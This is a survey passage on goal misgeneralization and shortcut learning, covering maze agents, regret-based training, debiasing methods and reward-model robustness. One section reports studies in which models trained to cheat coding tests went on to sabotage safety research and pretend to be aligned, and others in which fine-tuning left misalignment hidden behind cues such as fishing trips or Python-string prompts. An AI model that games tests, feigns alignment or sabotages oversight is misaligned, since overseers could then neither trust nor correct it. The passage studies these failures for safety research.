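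Designers can't always foresee which constant feature of training will change. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange someone's social life. It might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange what the person wants, and then argue against video calls once the pandemic begins.

Making an agent more capable doesn't necessarily correct a misgeneralized goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them with a learned reward. If the scores are systematically biased, better predictions let the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

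### Wrong goal or wrong reward

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward, and in the other it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent gets little of the intended reward and, on average,

P(path | agent with some goal) > P(path | device)

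They tested this on a small grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of having a goal for an agent that went to the place where its target used to be, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck after its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't set a threshold for "little" reward.

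Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. It occurs when the system can achieve the intended goal in a new setting, at least after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a wrongly specified reward by applying the training reward to the bad behaviour. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly, so the reward was right and the agent misgeneralized. If the bad behaviour scores well, the reward itself was wrong, as when a chatbot adds compliments because a faulty reward model scores them highly.

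Sources differ on whether goal misgeneralization is distinct from reward hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats them as separate causes of misalignment, while *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among terms synonymous with reward hacking or close to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur in the same system.

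When the reward is noisy, it may be impossible to tell whether a model misgeneralized or was rewarded for the bad behavior. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and applied this to a harmful one. But the people who judged its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the advice. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the judges had disagreed about such questions.

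### When conflict cases are rare

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun isn't a general threshold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows why ordinary training can ignore rare conflict cases, and studies an alternative that should not ignore them.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finding the cheese in a maze and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Reinforcement learning never reaches the best possible average. If training stops within 0.02 points of it, the result may be this agent. In new mazes where the cheese is always elsewhere, the same agent could score almost nothing.

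Their first theorem generalises this example. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a fraction α of training levels are conflict cases, and that training may stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average reward. In deployment, a fraction β of levels are conflict cases, and in each of them some way of pursuing the substitute goal earns over C less than the best possible reward. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy at which training may stop that pursues the substitute goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible average reward there. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier to learn.

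The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, where

regret = best possible reward in a level − the agent's reward in that level

An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can fill the training set with mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. These mazes may have been only 1% of the original mix, but the agent's regret in them is close to 1.

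The second theorem states that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also earns within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. Regret is the amount by which a policy's reward falls short of the best possible. Because the agent can observe which level it is in, an optimal policy has zero regret in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels.

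This guarantee has several conditions:

- The adversary must find the levels with the highest regret. If it falls somewhat short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
- The levels available for training must include the kinds of conflict case that will occur in deployment.
- The reward in those levels must be correct.
- If the agent can't observe everything relevant about a level, the bound is looser.

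Designers don't have to know the substitute goal in advance, which is a large advantage over adding conflict cases by hand. If the agent simply trained on the levels where it scores lowest, an adversary could choose impossible mazes forever. Using regret avoids this problem because an impossible maze has zero regret, since no agent could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second, and the third was a version of the game with keys and chests. They varied the share of conflict cases from 0.001% to 10%. Training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralization in the corner and key games until about 10% of the levels were conflict cases. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent it.

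In the corner game, every regret-based method tested succeeded when conflict cases made up 1% of the original mix of levels. The most flexible method made new levels by changing existing ones. When given the exact regret for each level, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of conflict cases tested. But if the original mix contained no conflict cases, a method could succeed only if its changes could create some.

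Researchers usually can't calculate exact regret, because this requires knowing the best possible reward. The realistic version estimated that reward using the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level. This failed badly in the key game, where the flexible method did worse than training on random levels. An agent that spends its time collecting keys rarely finds out how many chests it could have opened, so its estimated regret is low and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs.

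### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

None of this predicts which goal an agent will learn when several fit the reward. In maze experiments on this question, Brown and Young trained 108 agents on one coloured shape or on two in sequence, then tested each agent's choices on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

The agents chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, although their training had given them no reason to prefer one to another. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the same kind of formula that turns human comparisons into rewards, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. An agent that preferred A to B and B to C therefore usually preferred A to C.

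The cross influenced these preferences more than any other feature, and black influenced them least, probably because the maze walls were also black. The agents generally favoured shape over colour, but this didn't hold for every agent. In a test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young's agents also varied. One trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things.

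An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still went for blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger and the new feature developed less. This resembles gradient starvation, in which a feature that already fits the labels slows the learning of other features.

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young assume that an object's value to an agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its total value to a fixed target, and each feature gets a share of the increase in proportion to its salience. With their fitted numbers, the target is about 1.43 and the saliences are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. Ignoring smaller effects between features, and starting from zero, the method gives:

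| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

After training on the red diamond, red alone contributes 0.80, so a red cross is only 0.63 short of the target. The cross contributes about two thirds of that, less than half of what it would contribute without the earlier training.

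The full method has 57 fitted parameters and covers 298 agents, some of which trained with distracting objects. On training sequences it hadn't seen, its average error (KL divergence) was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for random guessing and 0.207 for a version that considered only the last goal. A version that ignored the order of the goals had an error of 0.155, so order mattered much less overall than in the table.

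These mazes had no right answer, because if the intended goal is a red cross, an agent can reasonably go for either a red ring or a blue cross. The study therefore measures how goals generalise rather than how often they generalise wrongly. It also used only one type of network and one training run per sequence, but it's still good evidence that earlier training can leave an agent with goals that can't be inferred from its latest reward.

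### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

A language model begins reward training with far more concepts than a maze agent, and training on one narrow task can affect many of them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

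Training on reward hacking (earning reward through a loophole) can have a similar effect. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant exploited flaws in the grading of harmless tasks. The models then exploited flaws in unfamiliar tasks, and some also misbehaved in unrelated ways.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found the same thing when they used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose tests the models could cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. The cheating itself was not goal misgeneralization, because the training mistakenly rewarded it, but nobody had rewarded the sabotage.

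Reproductions with open models have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that several models learned to cheat reliably, but that wider misconduct varied a lot between models and tests. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but its average rate of misconduct across six tests was 12.8%. A comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat in training also became slightly more prone to misconduct, which makes the effect of cheating harder to measure.

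Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions failed. Misconduct on other tasks rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

A model that learns to exploit some loopholes doesn't always exploit new ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of these exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar ones more often whether or not anyone asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

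One explanation is that cheating is evidence about what kind of assistant the model is supposed to be. To use invented figures, suppose a model initially gives "well-meaning assistant" 1,000 times the probability of "assistant that cheats whenever it can", and that the first would exploit a broken test 1% of the time and the second 50%. Each example of cheating then multiplies the odds of the cheating assistant by 50, so two examples make it more likely than the well-meaning one. Because the model already associates cheating with other misconduct, other misconduct becomes more likely too.

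*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) offers some evidence that the earlier associations matter. Models' internal activations on test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, predicted how well aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

### Changing what the cheating means

If this explanation is right, developers could reduce the spread by giving cheating an innocent reason. In inoculation prompting, they do this by stating in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable. In the example above, a well-meaning assistant with permission might exploit a test 40% of the time, so two examples would multiply the odds that the assistant is a cheating one by only about 1.6.

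Jose and Stastny report that inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. In their own experiments, models trained with such a prompt still cheated, but showed about as little other misconduct as models that never learned to cheat. Fixing the tests so that cheating was impossible also worked. Golechha and colleagues, however, saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in their models.

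Teaching the same excuse in advance increased misconduct. Jose and Stastny trained the Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct score was 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's stated view of a behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for that behaviour. Documents did work when they were used to create a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical view, rather than to replace an old one.

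Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies leave the misconduct in place but tie it to cues from training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model behaved well on ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

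Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations gave a similar result. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. The helpful examples were about other things, so they gave no evidence about how to behave in contexts that looked like code. The training data in the poison experiment contained no safe fish recipes, which would have been conflict cases.

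Inoculation prompts can also become cues for misaligned behavior. After GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, it sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under the same prompt. It did so 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written its own. In the second case, similar but harmless prompts had no such effect. Real reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, which may be why inoculation works better there.

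### The case for optimism

John Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* (2020) argues that loose supervision might be enough for a system that already understands the world. The argument relies on natural abstractions. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, capture nearly everything about them that matters at a distance, so very different learners should arrive at the same quantities. If "tree" and "what people value" are natural abstractions too, a system that learns to predict the world will form these concepts without labels, and fairly rough feedback could then pick out the right one. Wentworth gave only about a 10% chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce aligned AI.

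*Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (Turner and Pope, 2022) argues that a learner can acquire stable values about things in the real world from rewards that aren't defined in terms of those things. Genes can't describe a person's future friends, or justice. They build a brain with fairly crude rewards, such as those for sugar, warmth and company. Yet people come to care about particular friends and about justice, and many wouldn't give these up for a drug that triggered the rewards directly.

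The CoinRun results don't refute either argument. The agents started with no concepts, and "go right" was probably much easier to learn than "coin". A system that already had a clear concept of a coin might have learned the intended goal from the same rewards.

But even if a system has the right concept, feedback may not select it. "What the person giving feedback will approve of" may be just as natural an abstraction as "what is good for people", and a system could learn the first instead, like the human simulator in the vault example. The language models that labelled political statements by leaning when asked about accuracy show that a system can use a competing concept even without faulty labels.

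Emergent misalignment complicates both sides' arguments. It supports Wentworth's idea that narrow feedback can select a broad concept that a model already has, but that concept can equally be that of a villain. Good conduct can spread in the same way, as it did from health conversations to honest programming.

Evolution is a well-known counterexample to the argument from human values. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution optimised for reproduction, yet people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Turner and Pope's supporters can reply that childhood is a better comparison for training than evolution is, because evolution shaped brains only indirectly, through genes, whereas training changes a network directly, more like the way experience changes a brain.

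Childhood is a mixed precedent, though. It shows that crude rewards can produce lasting values, but not that whoever sets the rewards can choose those values. A child praised for good marks may come to love learning, winning or the praise itself. Human rewards may also be less crude than they look, since evolution had a very long time to tune social drives such as sympathy and shame. Nobody knows how to build equivalents of these drives into a machine.

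### Which kinds of looseness raise the risk

The most direct cause of goal misgeneralization is that the situations that would distinguish two goals never occur in training. Leaving out details that don't distinguish the goals is harmless.

Sparse rewards increase the risk because a substitute goal may provide more frequent feedback. Langosco and colleagues suggest this is one reason their agent learned to collect keys, which it did more often than it opened chests. Sparse rewards are less of a problem for a model that already tends to use the intended method.

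Random errors don't favour a substitute goal by themselves, but they can hide a small advantage of the intended goal. Suppose the intended goal earns 0.01 more per game on average, and random errors give each reward a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over n games then has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so it takes about 10,000 games for the advantage to reach twice the standard error. If conflict cases are common and the advantage is 0.1, about 100 games are enough.

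Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they can reward a substitute for the intended concept in the cases where the two differ. Strictly speaking, the reward is then wrong, and the system learns what it was taught. But what it learned may spread to behaviour that no reward covered. This happened with cheating on tests in some models and, more harmlessly, with the habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins.

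When a principle is vague, the model's pretraining prior determines which goal it learns. This raises the risk of goal misgeneralization if another goal is more salient to the model than the intended one. A CoinRun agent starts without any relevant concepts, so it could learn nothing from a vague principle.

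## Methods that separate the intended concept from its shortcuts

When a training signal fits both the intended concept and a shortcut, more of the same signal can't separate them, so a method has to add other information. Some methods use fuller captions or train on levels where an agent's regret is high. Others use labels for the shortcut itself, a few balanced examples, or a person's answer about one well-chosen photograph.

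### Labels for the shortcut

Suppose someone marks all 1,000 cow photographs for grass as well as for cows, which sorts them into four groups. Plain training minimises the average loss over all the photographs. Group-robust optimisation, usually called group DRO, minimises the loss of the group that does worst:

maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

The grass rule scores very badly on this objective because it gets every photograph in its worst group wrong. In practice, the algorithm keeps raising the weight of groups with high loss.

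Sagawa and colleagues found that this may make no difference to a large network. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it satisfies both objectives even if it has only memorised the rare groups. Group DRO helped much more once they stopped the network from fitting every example, either by penalising large weights far more than usual or by ending training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

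| Training settings | Waterbirds, plain | Waterbirds, group DRO | Hair colour, plain | Hair colour, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions made plain training worse, because a network that can't fit every example lowers its average loss most by fitting the common groups.

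Group DRO requires someone to suspect the shortcut and label it in every training example. If the network recognises cows by their ear tags, grouping the images by whether they show grass won't reveal that shortcut.

Some methods guess the groups instead. A plain model that relies on grass gets many beach cows wrong, so its mistakes help identify the conflict cases. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses the plain model's predictions to train a second model with contrastive learning. The training pulls together images of the same class that the plain model classified differently, and pushes apart images of different classes that it confused. The second model's worst-group accuracy was on average only 0.9 points below that of group DRO.

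A plain model that has memorised the conflict cases no longer gets them wrong. In *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2022) found that a plain model got only 11.7% of the conflict cases wrong on Waterbirds. They then deliberately made the model more biased by training its internal features to be redundant, which left little room for anything but the shortcut. The more biased model got 55.0% of the conflict cases wrong.

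Most of these methods still need some shortcut labels to choose the training settings. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) reports results for a method that trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% when researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, but 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy.

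None of these methods helps when nobody can check whether the concept applies. If people mislabel the cases where the concept and its shortcut conflict, giving those cases more weight trains the model to repeat their mistakes.

### Data from several environments

Sometimes nobody has labelled the shortcut, but the data come from several environments, such as different places or periods. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine photographs from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in the other, 90% do. The link between cows and grass varies, while the features that make an animal a cow stay the same. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the photographs for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

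Checking this exactly would require solving a separate training problem for each environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. Let Φ be the model's score for a photograph and Rₑ the average loss in environment e. They multiply the score by a number w, which stays at 1, and minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

If the slope isn't zero, scaling the scores up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, so the classifier isn't the best one there. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

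Suppose grass gives the right label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The best score for a model that uses only grass is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. A compromise score of 1.73 gives slopes of about +0.087 and −0.087, whose squares add up to 0.015. With λ = 100, the penalty is 1.5, but using grass lowers the combined loss by only 0.54 compared with guessing, so the model does better to ignore grass almost entirely. A feature that is equally reliable in both environments has no such penalty.

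IRM therefore needs the shortcut's reliability to vary across data sources while the concept's stays the same. If grass predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both countries, nothing in the data would lead IRM to reject it. Researchers often shuffle data from different sources together, which destroys the information IRM needs about where each example came from.

IRM doesn't require anyone to identify the conflict cases, so it appears to suit concepts that nobody can check. But if people write the labels in every environment, IRM could favour the human simulator over the direct translator in the vault example. What a person would believe predicts those labels everywhere, while the truth predicts them less well wherever people are easier to fool.

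### How well plain training does

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine training methods under identical conditions on a range of image datasets, each with several environments. Carefully tuned plain training did as well as the best of the others. It averaged 67.0% accuracy in new environments when researchers chose its settings using held-out data from the training environments, and 63.8% when they chose them by holding out one whole environment at a time. In *ERM++* (2023), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues improved plain training by more than 5% on five standard datasets, mostly through better choices of training length, starting weights and penalties.

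Qiao and Low found that no method was consistently best on correctly labelled photographs either. In their imbalanced version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 81.5% for plain training, 82.6% for group DRO and 78.5% for IRM. On celebrity photographs, the figures were 71.7%, 71.9% and 75.4%, respectively. Their group DRO results on the standard datasets were well below those of Sagawa and colleagues, and Qiao and Low attribute the gap to an incomplete search for good settings.

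Much of group DRO's large advantage in the table above may come from the group labels rather than from its objective, which would explain the apparent conflict with these results. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects results for plain training on a random subset with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 89.1%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On hair colour, it rose from 46.9% to 85.6%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. The exception was a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, where balancing reached only 68.9% and group DRO 77.7%. So when designers know the groups, balancing them often gives most of the improvement.

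### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues use balanced examples only to retrain a classifier's last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. They proceed as follows:

1. Train a network in the usual way on all the data, including the shortcut.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group, and record the network's features for each one.
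4. Fit a new last layer to these features, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

| Dataset | Plain training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

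These are worst-group accuracies. Average accuracy fell, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, as expected when a model stops using a background that usually predicts the label.

A new last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, so the network must have learned to recognise the birds even though it classified many of them by background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by training on Waterbirds images with no conflict cases. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably supplied much of its ability to recognise birds.

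They also trained networks from scratch on images that stacked a simple digit on a harder picture, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the harder picture's class with high accuracy when that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. For cars and trucks, this worked well only when at least 1% of the training images were conflict cases.

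Retraining the last layer fails when the network hasn't kept the core feature. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that selecting features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy. Retraining also had a limited effect when Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely more on shape than on texture. A new last layer raised its rate of choosing shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on images with altered textures gave 81.4%.

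People can't label the balanced set for concepts they can't check. The best hope is that a layer fitted to easy cases also works on hard ones, as the probes of the "quirky" models did to a considerable extent. But the easy cases may include none where the truth and human opinion differ.

### Predictors that disagree

Designers may have conflict cases without knowing which they are, in a pile of unlabelled photographs. Lee and colleagues use such photographs to find several rules that fit the training labels. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several last layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. It minimises

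Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(fᵢ)

L is head i's ordinary loss on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which is zero if one head's answers give no information about the other's. D keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected one, so that no head gives every unlabelled photograph the same answer.

Suppose the labelled photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand. The unlabelled set has 100 photographs, 25 for each combination of animal and background. Two heads that both use the background give the same answer every time, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one head uses the animal and the other the background, they agree on 50 photographs and disagree on 50, and their mutual information is zero. Both pairs fit the labels perfectly, but only the second pair minimises the information term.

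Training still hasn't determined which head is right. DivDis picks the photograph on which the heads differ most, such as a cow on sand, where the animal head gives a 95% probability of "cow" and the background head gives 5%. A person correctly labels it "cow", and that one label is enough for the designers to choose the animal head. A randomly chosen photograph would have a 50% chance of showing which head is right here, and a 5% chance if only 5% of the photographs were conflict cases.

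The labeller's answer has to be reliable, though. If the labeller makes random mistakes 10% of the time, a single query gives the wrong head 10% of the time, and a majority vote over three queries gives it about 2.8% of the time. More queries would not help if the labeller judged by the background, because the labeller would pick the wrong head each time.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with no conflict cases among the labelled images. With two heads and 16 queries, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 36.0% for the better of two independently trained networks. With four labels, it beat last-layer retraining with 128 labels. It reached only 55.0% on the ordinary hair-colour data.

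Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another in a similar method called D-BAT. The second network minimises its loss on the labelled data plus a multiple of the following term, averaged over the unlabelled data:

−log [ p₁(cow) × p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) × p₂(cow) ]

The expression in brackets is the chance that the two networks would disagree if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give "cow" 90%, the term is 1.71. If the second gives it only 10%, the term is 0.20. On digits whose colour always matched their label in training but was random in testing, plain training gave 12.3% accuracy and the better D-BAT network reached 90.2%. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% on tumour images from a new hospital, but barely improved on pictures of household items.

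Two networks can also disagree while relying on the same shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the unlabelled pictures are easy to tell apart from the training pictures, the second network can keep the shortcut and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that D-BAT and DivDis both depend heavily on how often the shortcut is wrong in the unlabelled data. D-BAT works best when the shortcut is wrong on every unlabelled example, and DivDis when it is wrong on half of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other proportions. Replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered accuracy by another 10 to 20 points, and training more predictors didn't make up for it. The paper also proves that for n test examples, there can be 2n − 1 predictors such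 that every pair disagrees on at least half of the examples and none is right on more than half. The learner must therefore already favour plausible concepts, because disagreement alone isn't enough to identify the intended one.

The queries are a serious obstacle for concepts that people can't check. In the vault, DivDis would need labels for exactly the scenes where a person can't detect the tampering. Lee and colleagues suggest getting around this by looking at which features each head uses. In their stacked images, a heat map showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so a person could choose between them without labelling a conflict case. It's much harder to see whether a head uses truth or believability. Designers could still treat disagreement between the heads as a warning and not act on either answer.

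### Dividing a budget between cheap and careful labels

Careful labels can be expensive, as when an expert has to search a long program for security flaws. Mallen and Belrose (2024) ask how to spend a fixed labeling budget in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. In their main experiments, a careful label costs $1 and a cheap one, from a small language model, costs $0.10. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cheap labels, then on the careful ones. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three sets of yes-or-no questions.

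| Budget | Accuracy | Best share of cheap labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A small budget doesn't cover enough careful labels to teach the task, so it's better to buy many cheap ones. With a large budget, cheap labels add nothing. In between, most of the early learning comes from cheap labels, and careful ones then correct the result. With a budget of $257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 careful ones, with about half the money spent on each.

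The accuracy that a labelling budget buys also depends on what the model already knows. Adding two labelled examples to each prompt raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%, probably by making the task more salient. The quality of those two labels hardly mattered, but the quality of the fine-tuning labels did. Larger models needed fewer labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 careful labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter Llama model knew, but didn't reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter one.

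Choosing which examples get careful labels can also help. Mallen and Belrose trained a model on cheap labels, then bought careful labels for the questions it was least certain about. Accuracy at a cost of $257 rose from 77% to 79%. This method resembles a DivDis query, but a model that relies confidently on a shortcut won't be uncertain about the conflict cases.

They didn't measure reliance on shortcuts, and they had no benchmark reliable enough to test for accuracy above 99%. Their approach can handle concepts that are expensive to check, but it still needs some correct labels. Spending more on experts won't correct a mistake that even the most careful expert shares with the cheap labeller.

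### Comparisons that change one attribute

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes how to make reward models less reliant on shortcuts by adding two kinds of artificial comparison to their training data. To make one kind, a language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to change one attribute at a time. These pairs train the reward model to respond to that attribute. But a rewrite that makes an answer more accurate may also make it longer, so the pairs can contain shortcuts too.

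To counter this, the method takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful for the unrelated question, so a difference in length or formatting shouldn't affect the score.

Ties can help in the compliment example. The most easily swayed group of labellers produced a reward model with a weight of 0.66 on correctness and 1.07 on a compliment. Suppose designers add 1,000 ties to that group's 1,000 comparisons, and only one answer in each tie has a compliment. The Bradley–Terry loss for a tie is lowest when both answers have the same score. Fitting the combined data gives a weight of about 1.22 on correctness and 0.26 on a compliment, so a wrong answer would need five compliments, rather than one, to outscore a correct answer without any.

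A real reward model is more flexible than this two-weight formula. It could learn to ignore compliments in irrelevant answers and keep rewarding them in relevant ones, which would fit both the ties and the labellers' choices. Ties between relevant answers would prevent this, but someone would have to make sure that the two answers in each tie were equally good.

Designers don't need to know which answer was correct to create ties on unrelated questions, so they could produce them even for questions that no person can answer. The rewritten pairs, however, require the language model to identify which version is more accurate. If its rewrites reflect the labellers' mistaken belief, they will train the reward model to make the same mistake.
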